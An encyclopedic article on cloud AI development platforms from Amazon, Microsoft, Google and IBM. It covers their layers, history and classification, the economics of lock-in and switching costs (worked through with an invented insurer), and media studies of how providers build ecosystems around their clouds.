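# AI development platforms as ecosystems: lock-in, changing behaviour and control over what is built on them

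## What AI development platforms offer and how they came about

An AI development platform is a cloud service that rents out computing power, model-building tools and ready-made models for AI applications. The best-known in late 2026 are Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Azure Machine Learning, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (called Vertex AI until April 2026), and IBM's watsonx, the successor to Watson. Insurers, hospitals, retailers and software firms use them to add document reading, translation, forecasting or chat to their own products without owning a model or the machines that run it. These applications depend on the platform for as long as they run, and economists, competition authorities and software researchers have examined the terms of that dependence.

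### Cloud computing and AI as a service

Cloud computing means renting computing resources over the internet. The provider keeps a large pool of machines, which customers use when they need to, paying for what they use. Providers sell at three levels. Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare machines, storage and network connections, and installs and maintains whatever runs on them. Under platform as a service, the provider also looks after the operating system and development tools, and the customer brings only its code and data. Under software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as web email, and controls little beyond the settings. Each step up saves the customer work and leaves more decisions to the provider.

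AI as a service applies the same idea to AI functions, which customers use over the internet and pay for by use. *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Lins, Pandl and colleagues, 2021) applies the three levels to AI, based on a literature review and interviews with people in the field. The bottom level is AI infrastructure services, which provide processors, storage and networks. Training a large neural network on ordinary processors takes far too long, so customers rent graphics processors or chips that the cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's tensor processing units. Amazon makes its own too, and *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) counts a new one among the main launches at the company's conference this December.

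The next layer, AI developer services, consists of programming frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, coding environments, and tools that clean data and format it for a model. The top layer holds AI software services, many of which give access to a model that the provider has already trained. The customer's program sends a request, such as a photograph, through an API (application programming interface, a defined way for one program to send requests to another) and gets back an answer, such as a list of the objects in the photograph. The customer never sees the model and can usually do little to change it.

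The top layer described by Lins and colleagues also includes services that guide customers through building their own models, such as Azure Machine Learning and IBM Watson Studio. But they give Azure ML Studio, from the same Microsoft family, as an example of the developer layer. The overlap does little harm, but it suggests that the layers classify functions better than products, since a large provider sells all three layers under one account. A clearer distinction is between tools for making a model and access to a model that someone else has made and continues to run.

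Different companies may own different layers under a single application, creating what the Karlsruhe group call "entangled cloud supply chains". They also list "complexity abstraction" as a feature of all AI services. The provider hides the technical detail and, in doing so, takes over control of the service and responsibility for it.

### One application, module by module

A hypothetical insurer receives thousands of claims a week by email, web form and post. It wants software to read each claim, send it to the right team and show the handler which policy clause applies.

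The insurer begins by copying several years of past claims into the cloud's storage service, where the other modules can read them. Software that learns from examples needs the right answer for each one, so somebody has to label every past claim, for example as motor, water damage or possible fraud. The insurer's own staff can do this in a labelling tool, or it can hire help. Geske, Hofmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gateways to Artificial Intelligence*, point to SageMaker Ground Truth, an Amazon service that gives customers access to a crowd of labellers.

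The insurer can train a classifier, a model that assigns each claim to one of a fixed set of categories. This involves cleaning the data, deciding which features of a claim the model should use, picking a type of model and its settings, training it, and testing it on claims that were not in its training data. Alternatively, the insurer can write plain-language instructions for a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude are the main examples. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* describes a catalogue of more than 200 foundation models.

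The sorter needs a search index over the policy documents to find the right clause. The indexing software cuts the documents into passages and uses a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a claim arrives, the software converts it the same way, fetches the nearest passages and passes them to the language model with the claim. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Google sells it as RAG Engine and Vector Search, Microsoft as Foundry IQ, and Amazon as Bedrock Knowledge Bases.

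Deployment puts the finished sorter on machines that answer requests around the clock, at an address where the insurer's claims system sends each new case. If the insurer has built an agent (a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps and calls other software), the agent also needs somewhere to store its progress between steps. Google's runtime does this for long-running agents, and a companion service, Memory Bank, lets them recall information from earlier sessions. Monitoring tools record requests and answers and score live traffic for quality. Access control determines which employees and programs may see a claim. Microsoft's documentation describes role-based control, in which permissions attach to a job such as claims handler, and Google gives each agent its own identity so that an administrator can trace what it did.

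Ownership divides roughly as follows, though the contract settles the details.

| Part of the claims sorter | What the insurer contributes | What the provider owns or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Claims, photographs, policy documents | The storage service and its interface |
| Labelling | The categories and the correct answers | The labelling tool and access to hired labellers |
| A model the insurer trains | Training data, settings, and often the finished model | Chips and training software |
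| A ready-made model | Instructions and test cases | The catalogue and the machines; the model belongs to its maker |
| Search index | The text | The index software, and usually the model that produces the numbers |
| Deployment | Application code | The runtime and the address that answers requests |
| Monitoring | The standard for a good answer | The recording and scoring tools |
| Access control | The list of who may do what | The identity system that enforces it |

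Some of the insurer's contributions are easier to move to another provider than others. Instructions to a language model are just text, so they are easy to move. A model that the insurer trained itself may be portable as well. MLJAR, one of the platforms that Geske and colleagues examined, lets customers train a model and download it to run locally. The search index is harder to move because the numbers in it work only with the model that produced them. An insurer that lost access to that model would have to compute the whole index again. Access rules and runtime settings are specific to one provider, so the insurer would have to rewrite them for another.

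### How the platforms got their present names

*Cloud Platforms for Developing Generative AI Solutions* (Patel, Raut and colleagues, 2024) describes the history of these platforms as a series of stages. Cloud providers first rented out virtual machines on which customers ran their own AI software. They then added managed services for training and deployment, such as SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning, followed by pre-trained models behind APIs, such as Google's Cloud Vision AI, and more recently specialised hardware. This seems about right as an account of where the industry put its effort, but the order was less neat in practice, since IBM was selling ready-made language functions some years before Amazon released SageMaker.

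IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM opened it to outside developers from 2013, and over the next few years turned it into separate services for conversation, translation, speech and text analysis that programmers could call from their own software. It later withdrew several of these services. In May 2023 IBM launched watsonx. Customers train, test and deploy models in watsonx.ai, store and manage data in watsonx.data, and use watsonx.governance to keep applications within company policy and regulation. The platform's model catalogue includes IBM's own Granite models and those of other makers, such as Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral.

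Microsoft has changed names most often. It introduced Azure Machine Learning in 2014 for teams that train their own models, and its product guide still lists it as a managed platform for machine learning. Prebuilt functions for vision, speech and translation formed a separate family, Cognitive Services, now called Foundry Tools according to *The Complete Overview of Azure AI Services and Tools*, a guide by the consultancy Synextra. Alrafay Global's *Microsoft Foundry* traces the platform meant to bring these products together from Azure AI Studio to Azure AI Foundry to its current name, Microsoft Foundry. When Ulag (2026) announced the latest additions this November in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, the parts on sale included Foundry Models, Foundry Agent Service, Foundry IQ and Foundry Tools. Microsoft still runs two portals side by side, and customers may have to use the one marked "classic"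 to find projects that date from the earlier arrangement.

Google's early offerings were AI Platform, a service for training and running models, and AutoML, which built models from a customer's data with little or no code. Google merged them in May 2021 as Vertex AI and added foundation models two years later. On 22 April 2026, Google announced a replacement for Vertex AI in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026). Google now delivers Vertex AI's services, and all future updates to them, only through the new platform, whose tools centre on building, running and supervising agents.

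Amazon, by contrast, has kept two products with fairly stable identities. SageMaker dates from 2017 and gives customers an environment for developing, training and deploying their own models, with prepared notebooks of code for common tasks. Bedrock, which Amazon announced in April 2023 and opened to all customers that September, offers foundation models from several companies through a single API, along with extras such as Guardrails, a filter that blocks unwanted content and removes personal details whichever model is used. This December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock and a way to run Anthropic's Claude models inside a customer's own data centre on what Amazon calls AI Factories. The intended buyers are regulated industries. An insurer, for example, could keep its claims data in its own building while using Amazon's system.

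### How researchers sort the platforms

Researchers have had trouble agreeing on a name for these platforms. Lins and colleagues, whose definition covers cloud systems for deploying, developing, training and managing AI models, found several terms in use, including "machine learning as a service", "deep learning as a service" and "inference as a service". Four years later, Tan (2025) wrote in *Conceptualizing the Business Model of Machine Learning as a Service Platform* that authors still used such terms interchangeably, which makes their findings hard to compare.

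Geske and colleagues made the most detailed early attempt to classify AI development platforms. Searching Google and two software directories, they found 31 platforms, including SageMaker, IBM Watson, Google Cloud AI Platform and Microsoft's Azure AI, as well as products from small firms that sold banking chatbots or stock planning for grocers. They used these platforms, earlier research and 14 interviews with practitioners to build a taxonomy of eleven dimensions in three groups. One group covers the customer's industry, the activity it wants help with, and whether it needs the service continuously or for a single project. Another covers what the platform offers, from pricing to whether customers can write code on it. The third covers whether outside firms contribute and what they supply. Two of the researchers then independently classified every platform using its public website and settled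 their differences by discussion.

Thirteen of the 31 platforms let customers both develop and deploy models. Nine sold only ready-to-use functions, three offered only deployment, three combined ready-made with customisable services, and the remaining three were marketplaces or labelling firms. Twenty-four sold additional help such as data labelling, staff training or engineering support. From this pattern, Geske and colleagues inferred a sliding scale on which platforms that require more development work also give customers more freedom in what they design. SageMaker is near the high end and a finished chatbot is at the low end. Platforms that sell only supporting services or resources fall outside the scale.

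Economists use "ecosystem" to mean a platform together with the independent firms whose products depend on it and add to its value. Geske and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 platforms they studied had no third-party integration, which makes it awkward to describe them as ecosystems. They responded by choosing a definition of "platform" that does not require third-party integration. One interviewee told them his company had stopped calling itself a platform because customers took the word for marketing. Because the count includes a chatbot start-up and Google as one platform each, it does not show what share of customers used a platform with outside contributors. The researchers also describe their analysis as static and call for others to repeat it.

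In a later literature review, *Towards 'Lightweight' Artificial Intelligence*, Sundberg and Holmström (2022) distinguished analytics, learning, conversational and distributed platforms, but reported that the four types were converging and generally moving towards tools that need little code. Tan, in a master's thesis at Delft, studied 24 platforms that cover the whole process from preparing data to monitoring a running model, and sorted them by business model. "Cloud orchestrators" such as SageMaker and Vertex AI own the infrastructure and charge mainly by consumption. "Data orchestrators" such as Snowflake and Databricks start from the systems where a company already keeps its data. Aggregators own no infrastructure, so they assemble other firms' tools, and niche specialists do customised work for particular industries.

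Tan argues that the cloud orchestrators create lock-in by bundling machine learning into infrastructure that customers already rent. The thesis draws on platform documentation and other public material, which is good evidence of the bundling. But the documentation contains almost nothing about whether customers who wanted to leave were able to.

### What language models changed

Tan deliberately left out generative AI platforms, and the papers by Geske, Lins and their colleagues predate ChatGPT. They describe a market in which customers mostly trained models or bought single-purpose functions. Geske's scale rests on a trade-off between effort and freedom, which language models have changed. The insurer's developer can now have the same model sort claims, summarise medical reports and draft letters by rewriting its instructions, without a training run. The insurer still needs a set of claims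 with known answers to check how often the model sorts them wrongly, but this test set can be much smaller than a training set.

Rival clouds have also come to offer some of the same models. Google lists Claude, from its direct competitor Anthropic, beside its own Gemini models. Amazon sells Claude too, and in December 2026 it announced that Bedrock would carry OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, as the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch reported in *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Microsoft's October update, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), introduced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and also lists Claude among its topics. Some models are not tied to a cloud. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on a suitable machine, though its 1.1 trillion parameters require a large one.

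Control over when a model changes has shifted from the customer to the provider. A classifier that an insurer trained in 2019 stays the same until the insurer retrains it. A hosted language model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider decides when to offer a new version and when to retire the old one, which then stops responding to requests.

Providers have also added more modules around the model to give agents memory, identities, tools and a place to run. Microsoft advertises a catalogue of more than 1,400 tools that an agent can connect to. Google says its kit for building agents works with any company's models, and Microsoft makes a similar promise for its API. Neither promise covers the memories an agent has built up, or its permissions and records.

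### Lock-in and the three concerns

Firms like the invented insurer are downstream developers, meaning firms or people who build an application on a provider's platform or model. Many of them have customers of their own. Payhawk, which sells software for managing company spending, built its assistants on Google's platform. In Gerstenhaber and Bachman's announcement, one of its engineers credits Memory Bank with cutting the time users spend submitting expenses by more than half. The figure is Payhawk's own and appears in a supplier's advertisement, but the example shows how a hosted component can become part of what a downstream developer sells.

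A switching cost is everything that a customer must spend or risk to move to another provider, including fees, engineering hours and the chance that the application works less well afterwards. A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a provider it would otherwise leave. Lock-in is hard to observe from outside because a satisfied customer who stays is not locked in, however high the switching costs. Multi-homing means using two or more competing providers at the same time. Patel and colleagues report that organisations are adopting it partly to limit lock-in. An insurer might, for instance, keep its claims with Microsoft while sending some requests to a model on Bedrock.

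Dependence on these platforms raises three concerns. The first is whether customers can leave. Changing models looks much easier than changing clouds. To replace GPT with Claude inside Foundry, the insurer would revise its instructions and rerun its tests, but to leave Microsoft altogether it would have to move or rebuild nearly everything in the table above. The second concern is that a provider's update may alter an application already in use. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that the default model behind Memory Bank changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 29 June 2026, so a customer relying on the default would have got a different model without changing its own code. The third is how far providers control what others build, through usage policies (the rules on what customers may do with a service) and through their ability to refuse or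 cut off access.

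## Economic theory: why ecosystems form and when customers are locked in

Two bodies of economic theory are relevant to whether a customer can leave a platform. One explains why independent firms gather around a platform and stay there. The other covers how prices change between a single buyer and a single seller once switching would be expensive for the buyer. Economists developed both before providers began selling access to language models, and some parts fit AI platforms better than others.

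### What holds an ecosystem together

*Towards a theory of ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2018) leaves generic complementarities out of its definition of an ecosystem. In a generic complementarity, people use products together but can buy each one separately, and the manufacturers have no reason to coordinate. For example, making tea takes a cup, boiling water and a tea bag, but any cup works with any bag.

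Unique and supermodular complementarities are two of the closer relationships between products. In a unique complementarity, one product does not work without a particular other product, or is worth most with it, as a phone app needs its operating system. In a supermodular complementarity, more of one thing makes another more valuable, as a larger choice of apps does for a phone. The dependence can be one-sided, since a phone works well without most of its apps.

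The definition also requires that no single firm control the whole. Toyota decides what its suppliers provide and at what cost, so Jacobides and colleagues class its network as a supply chain. Apple is the hub of an ecosystem because it sets the rules of its App Store but lets developers choose which apps to write and, within limits, what to charge. Ecosystems depend on modularity, meaning that separate firms can make separate parts as long as the parts fit an agreed interface.

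Members stay in an ecosystem because joining takes an investment that is worth less elsewhere. A small firm that writes a fraud-detection tool for Microsoft's agent catalogue, for example, has to fit the tool to Microsoft's formats and learn what Microsoft's customers want. The more of that work it would have to redo for Amazon's catalogue, the more it would lose by leaving and the stronger its interest in Microsoft's success.

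The invented insurer from the previous section is a buyer with switching costs. It is not a complementor (a firm that sells a product that works with the platform and makes it more useful), because its claims sorter does nothing for Microsoft's other customers. The complementors are toolmakers, consultancies and model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral. Ecosystem theory deals mostly with them, whereas complaints about lock-in usually concern buyers like the insurer.

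A hub can also turn a generic complement into a specific one. Coffee and coffee machines were once generic complements, like tea bags and cups, until Nestlé put its coffee into Nespresso capsules and encouraged manufacturers such as Krups to design machines around them. A language model that takes in text and returns text is still fairly generic, but agent memory that only one provider's runtime can read is closer to a specific complement.

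A hub can push this only so far. Jacobides and colleagues point out that when investments are harder to redeploy, current members become more committed, but new ones are harder to recruit because they fear being stuck. That may be why providers advertise development kits that work with anyone's models while keeping memory and identity services to themselves, although the fact that customers already use several models would be enough to explain the open kits. A large market share does not guarantee a hub's position either. Symbian once had 67% of the market for smartphone operating systems and still lost it to Android.

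### Network effects

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish two reasons customers buy repeatedly from the same firm. Switching costs arise when a customer wants its own purchases to work with each other, usually over time. Network effects arise when a customer wants to be compatible with other customers, and strong network effects can tip a whole market to one firm. Switching costs lock in customers individually, and several sellers can coexist, each with its own locked-in customers.

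Direct network effects, in which users gain because others join, are weak on AI platforms. An insurer, for example, gains nothing when a competitor signs up to Bedrock. Indirect effects are more plausible, because a platform with more customers attracts more tools, consultants and engineers who know how it works. But a toolmaker that sells on every large platform gives none of them an advantage over the others.

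The data network effect, in which more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users, is disputed. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024) argued in a submission to Japan's competition authority that such effects are unlikely to matter much in generative AI. This seems right for business platforms, because the provider would need to train its models on customers' requests, and an insurer, for example, is unlikely to allow that with its claims. It is less clearly right for a consumer chatbot that learns from its conversations.

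### Low prices first, higher prices later

Switching costs therefore matter more for a customer like the insurer. The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer has two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods, and the sellers cannot commit in the first period to a price for the second.

The figures in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose serving the insurer costs either of two providers 480,000 a year, and changing provider would cost the insurer 250,000. In the second year the rival will not charge less than 480,000, so moving would cost the insurer 730,000 in total, and its current provider can charge just under that. In the first year the insurer is still free to choose, and both providers know that winning it will bring 250,000 of profit later. They therefore bid the first-year price down to 230,000, well below cost.

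The insurer pays 960,000 over the two years, the same as it would have paid with no switching cost. The seller charges *c*₁ − *s* in the first period and *c*₂ + *s* in the second, where *c* is its cost in each period and *s* is the switching cost, so *s* cancels out of the total. A below-cost opening offer therefore need not be predatory, and a high price in year two does not prove that the customer got a bad deal overall.

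Farrell and Klemperer consider this result misleading about real markets for several reasons. Customers buy too much while the price is low and too little once it rises. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, where buyers may choose a fancier printer than they need and then print too little. Sellers may also spend their expected profits on marketing rather than on discounts, and a very low opening price attracts customers who leave as soon as it ends.

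A seller can also exploit a locked-in customer by letting quality slip without changing the price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models this with an AI vendor and the organisation that deploys its system. The deployer can monitor the system and find faults, but if leaving is expensive, the vendor has less reason to fix them because the deployer is unlikely to leave. This matters especially for hosted models, which providers can change while customers are using them.

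When a seller has to charge old and new customers the same price, as a provider with a public price list does, a price cut also reduces what it earns from existing customers. A provider with many locked-in customers therefore tends to keep its prices high, and smaller rivals undercut it to win new customers. Economists call this the "fat-cat" effect. In Klemperer's account, it makes large market shares shrink and small ones grow. It also implies that a new AI platform should find it fairly easy to win new projects and hard to win existing ones.

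Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them. The main exception is a market where customers expect any price cut to last. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on profits, and he can offer only a small amount of laboratory work in support.

AI platforms may sell one product cheaply and make their profit on another. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as the price of model output falls, profits move to the interfaces and stored state around the model. Shops do something similar when they advertise cheap milk and profit from the rest of the basket. A customer who compares providers by the price of their models would miss the mark-up on these other products.

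### When it pays to move

A customer gains by switching only if the monthly saving multiplied by the months remaining exceeds the switching cost. If the monthly bill is *b*, the months remaining are *T* and the switching cost is *S*, then the rival's discount, as a fraction of the bill, must exceed *S* ÷ (*b* × *T*).

If a customer's bill is 40,000 a month with 24 months left to run, the total is 960,000. If moving costs 250,000, the rival has to be about 26% cheaper, charging less than about 29,600 a month. If moving costs 60,000, a discount of about 6% is enough. The table shows how moving costs of these sizes might arise for the insurer.

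| Source of cost | What the insurer has to do | Changing the model only | Leaving the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Copy out claims and documents, pay egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), rebuild the search index | 0 | 35,000 |
| Code | Rewrite the parts that call the provider's runtime, access and monitoring services | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Staff skills | Learn another provider's tools | 5,000 | 30,000 |
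| Tuned models and instructions | Retrain or rewrite, then test again on claims with known answers | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Security approvals | Repeat the security and privacy reviews | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Committed spending | Pay what remains of a minimum-spend contract | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 60,000 | 250,000 |

The gap between changing models and leaving a cloud is an assumption built into the table, so the table is not evidence for it. The table does show that the gap would come mostly from code, data and the spending commitment, which are largely unaffected by a change of model.

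Instructions are easy to copy to another model but may not work as well there. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites tests in which differently worded instructions with the same meaning produced different results and changed which model came out best. It also cites work showing that small add-ons trained for one version of a model can perform worse after the provider updates it. Most of the 30,000 in that row would therefore be spent on testing. The total in the row would be lower if the insurer moved to another cloud that sells the same model.

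Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once per supplier, from transactional costs, which it incurs at every switch. Staff who have learned both Azure and Amazon's tools can return to either with little retraining, but copying the data back costs money again. A minimum-spend contract differs from both because it is a payment to the provider and takes no engineering time. It also has an end date, so leaving is usually cheapest at renewal.

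Switching becomes harder to justify as time passes. With 12 months left instead of 24, the rival in the first example would have to be 52% cheaper. With six months left, even a free rival would not be worth switching to. The switching cost also tends to grow as the application ages. *Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*, a case study of the firms around OpenAI, describes how provider-specific prompt libraries, test suites, monitoring data and compliance records accumulate.

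The 6% figure is too low for a customer that changes only its model, because it saves only on the part of the bill that pays for the model. If the model accounts for half of the 40,000, the new one has to be 12.5% cheaper. Changing models can still be the easier move, but comparing switching costs alone overstates the difference.

The rule ignores interest and treats the incumbent's price as fixed. In practice the incumbent can match the rival's offer closely enough that the customer stays and is no worse off. A rival can also pay the switching cost itself, as American long-distance phone companies did with one-off payments to customers who changed carrier. In the insurer's calculation, a migration credit of 250,000 is equivalent to a 26% discount over two years.

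### The case that lock-in does little harm

Market growth is the best argument against worrying about lock-in. A provider that raises its list price to earn more from existing customers also deters new ones, and Farrell and Klemperer note that faster growth generally means lower prices in economic models of lock-in. While many firms are still choosing their first AI platform, competition for them protects firms that have already chosen. This protection is weaker for large customers who negotiate prices privately, and it will fade as growth slows.

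*Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that competition from cheap new models limits what sellers of closed models can charge for a given quality, even when no users switch.

Customers can also prepare by multi-homing. A customer that has already learned to use a second provider and completed the security reviews there can believably threaten to move the rest of its work. Farrell and Klemperer describe how US federal agencies used their purchasing in the late 1970s to force mainframe makers to make their systems compatible with those of rivals. The modern equivalent is a layer of the customer's own software that translates each request into the format of whichever provider is needed. The OpenAI case study recommends such a layer, although somebody has to build and maintain it.

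Shared standards could reduce some switching costs for everyone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a common way to connect to outside tools, so toolmakers do not have to write a separate connector for each provider. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, MCP lowers these costs only in part, because sign-in, model choice and user experience still vary between providers.

Compatibility can also raise the price customers pay. Suppose provider A can supply storage for 10 and a model for 20, while provider B can supply them for 15 and 12. If customers can mix the two, each provider sells the part it can supply at lower cost and charges just under the other's cost, so the customer pays about 15 + 20 = 35. If customers must buy everything from one provider, B wins the contract but can charge no more than A's total cost of 30. This effect, which Farrell and Klemperer take from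 work by Einhorn, depends heavily on there being only two sellers. If a third seller has costs of 11 and 13, the customer pays about 24 when mixing and 27 for a bundle. With at least three large clouds competing, this is a weak argument for keeping AI platforms incompatible.

Committing to one platform also has value. The insurer may get a better product sooner by using everything its provider offers instead of only the features common to every cloud. If that saves 12,000 a month in engineering, it saves 288,000 over two years, which more than covers the 250,000 cost of leaving at the end. Accepting this kind of lock-in can be sensible. But the saving is visible from the first month and the exit cost is not, so a manager can easily overlook the exit cost.

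Farrell and Klemperer considered most of these points in general terms and still favoured compatibility. They argue that incompatible products are often more profitable for sellers, especially dominant ones, even when they are less efficient. Sellers therefore probably choose incompatibility too often.

### Building software in-house

A newer argument is that AI itself loosens lock-in, because firms can use it to write software they used to rent. In early 2026, investors worried that this would ruin business software vendors. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks this fear is overstated for most kinds of application but accepts part of the reasoning on lock-in. A firm that builds its own program owns the code, controls its data and business logic, and escapes the application vendor's proprietary formats and workflows, but it comes to depend on AI infrastructure,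 meaning model APIs, cloud computing and coding tools.

Klotz considers this the milder dependence because several companies offer comparable infrastructure and code can be moved between them. He would build simple internal tools, as well as custom applications that set a firm apart from its competitors, but would keep buying regulated standard software and critical systems such as core banking. However, firms pay the AI provider by use, so their costs depend on its prices, and the provider may see their source code and requirements. Running an open model on the firm's own machines avoids both problems, but Klotz thinks the results are weaker.

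A program that Claude wrote keeps running if the firm loses access to Claude, but a program that calls Claude to read each claim stops working. Klotz's case is strong for the first kind of program. For the second, its strength depends on how far the code relies on one provider's memory, identity and monitoring services, which are the expensive part of the insurer's table.

The same coding tools might also make leaving a cloud cheaper. If they halved the 90,000 that the insurer would spend on rewriting code, the total would fall to 205,000 and the discount it needs would fall from 26% to about 21%. Klotz wrote that coding agents in early 2026 were bad at migrating old systems with undocumented connections, but he expected their limits to shift. His framework is conceptual, and he says nobody has yet tested it across industries or firm sizes.

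### The size of the costs

Theory cannot supply the numbers in the insurer's table, and almost every conclusion above depends on them. Farrell and Klemperer found few studies that tried to measure switching costs directly. One put the cost of changing breakfast cereal at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Another estimated the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4% of the customer's loan. All of these studies assumed that customers ignore the future consequences of their choices, although most of the theory is about those consequences. There was even less evidence on cloud services. Biglaiser, Crémer and Mantovani, in *The Economics of the Cloud*, call the economic literature on the industry "meagre".

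Customers' behaviour alone does not show how locked in they are. In the simplest model nobody switches, because the incumbent always prices just low enough to keep its customer, so an absence of switching is compatible with high switching costs, low switching costs or satisfied customers. Spending on egress fees is also hard to interpret. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Into the cloud* describes the fees as a very small share of what cloud users pay. But the UK competition authority's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* warns that actual spending on them is a poor guide to their effect. A fee high enough to stop everyone leaving would raise no money from departures.

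Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud*, model two competing clouds over two periods and find that fees for moving data out harm users and that regulating them helps. Banning the fees, however, can reduce total welfare if moving data is expensive for the provider or if the customer's other switching costs are high. A ban can also lead providers to raise those other costs. Whether a ban is a good idea therefore depends on how much customers spend on rewriting code, retraining staff and repeating approvals. The only evidence on this is patchy and comes from usage records, migration tests and competition inquiries.

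## Document studies: how providers build ecosystems around their clouds

According to economic theory, cloud providers have a motive to attract outside firms and to make leaving expensive. Media researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Utrecht have searched the companies' own publications for evidence that they act on this motive. Using a method they call technography, the researchers closely read product catalogues, developer manuals, partnership announcements, blog posts and financial reports to work out how a system fits together and how its owner wants people to use it.

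Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) argue in *Big AI* that manuals are a better source than advertising, because developers would run into practical problems if a manual were wrong. That is a good reason to trust manuals on how a product works, but they are much weaker evidence of the provider's aims, and they don't show how many customers use the product.

### What the three clouds sell

In January 2023 van der Vlist and colleagues collected every product page linked from the directories of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and sorted the 852 products by hand. The largest groups were tools for developing and connecting applications (273) and computing infrastructure such as storage, databases and networks (240). Another 88 were for security, and 82 were for particular industries. Only 86, about a tenth, were in the AI and machine learning category.

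AI also appeared in many products outside that category. The researchers searched the documentation for "AI", "machine learning" and similar terms and found them for 49.2% of Google's products, 36.8% of Microsoft's and 9% of Amazon's. These percentages are a rough guide because they only measure whether the documentation mentions the terms. Amazon already had a wide range of AI services, and its low figure may only mean that it sold many narrow products or wrote plainer manuals. The figures also predate the generative AI launches of spring 2023 and would probably be higher now.

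The researchers then traced which product pages mentioned which other products and drew the results as a network. They describe cloud AI as a stack of infrastructure, models and applications, and all three companies sold every layer. Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms sat near the centre of the network. Google's manual for Vertex AI, for example, explained how to import data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, then label it and train a model on it. An insurer that already kept its claims in BigQuery would have found it convenient to train its classifier at Google too.

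A link between two manuals is good evidence that the provider has connected the products. It does not show that either product works badly without the other, which would make it expensive to move only one of them.

The same method identified products aimed at particular industries. For healthcare, Google sold a Medical Imaging Suite, Microsoft sold a Health Bot for building virtual assistants, and Amazon sold HealthLake, which transforms medical and insurance data. Packages like these save a hospital from assembling general-purpose parts. They also steer the hospital towards the same provider's storage and analysis services, since the industry pages contain many references to those services.

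### "Big AI" and platform power

The researchers use "Big AI" to mean the convergence of AI with the largest technology companies, whose infrastructure, resources and investment AI developers depend on. An earlier abstract, *BIG AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2023), defined it more strongly, as AI that would not be feasible without this support. A product catalogue cannot establish what would have happened without it. The 2024 study gives the example of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, which made Amazon its preferred cloud. This shows that Hugging Face uses Amazon, but it might have done as well with another host.

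The cloud companies themselves depend on Nvidia, whose share of the market for graphics processors Van der Vlist and colleagues put at over 80%. They see the chips that Google and Amazon design as a response to this. Here they draw on Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021). *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* includes such "enablers" in its account of AI as an ecosystem. It also describes national and sectoral systems that developed differently in China, the United States and the European Union, and a handful of firms that are building global ecosystems. This wider view is a useful check on the concept of "Big AI", which is based on three American companies. Van der Vlist and colleagues leave IBM, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent to future research.

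Media scholars call the spread of platforms into other parts of the economy "platformisation". According to Helmond's *The Platformization of Everything* (2026), the word once described platforms extending their infrastructure into new domains and now covers a broader change in how platforms organise digital life. In *The platformisation of artificial intelligence and the persistence of platform power* (2026), Helmond and van der Vlist ask whether generative AI is replacing platforms or extending them. They favour the second view, as their title suggests. Their argument fits a market in which customers reach most new models through clouds they already use, but it would fit less well if many firms began running open-weight models on their own machines.

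### How the services grew between 2017 and 2021

Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, traced how Amazon, Microsoft and Google arrived at their ranges of products, which a catalogue collected in one month cannot show. The study used old product pages saved by the Internet Archive, company blog posts, press releases and industry reports from January 2017 to April 2021. Luitse concludes that the three companies try to exercise power through vertical integration, complementary innovation and abstraction.

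Vertical integration means one company owns several layers of the stack and ties them together. Google rents out its tensor processing units only through its own cloud, and it tuned TensorFlow, its free programming framework, to run well on them. Amazon released its Inferentia chip in 2019 and Trainium a year later, and developers could use them only through Amazon's Neuron development kit or SageMaker. By April 2021 SageMaker had 23 components, covering tasks from labelling data to monitoring a finished model.

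Complementary innovation means adapting general technology to new industries, or encouraging other firms to do so. Amazon's Monitron, a system for monitoring industrial equipment, uses the same technology as Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon also connected its labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, to Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for hiring people to do small online tasks.

Lins and colleagues listed abstraction, the hiding of technical detail, as a feature of all AI services. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning Designer, for example, lets people who cannot program build a model by dragging blocks around a screen. In the period Luitse studied, customers who used it had to run their models on Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, so choosing the easy tool also determined where the model would run.

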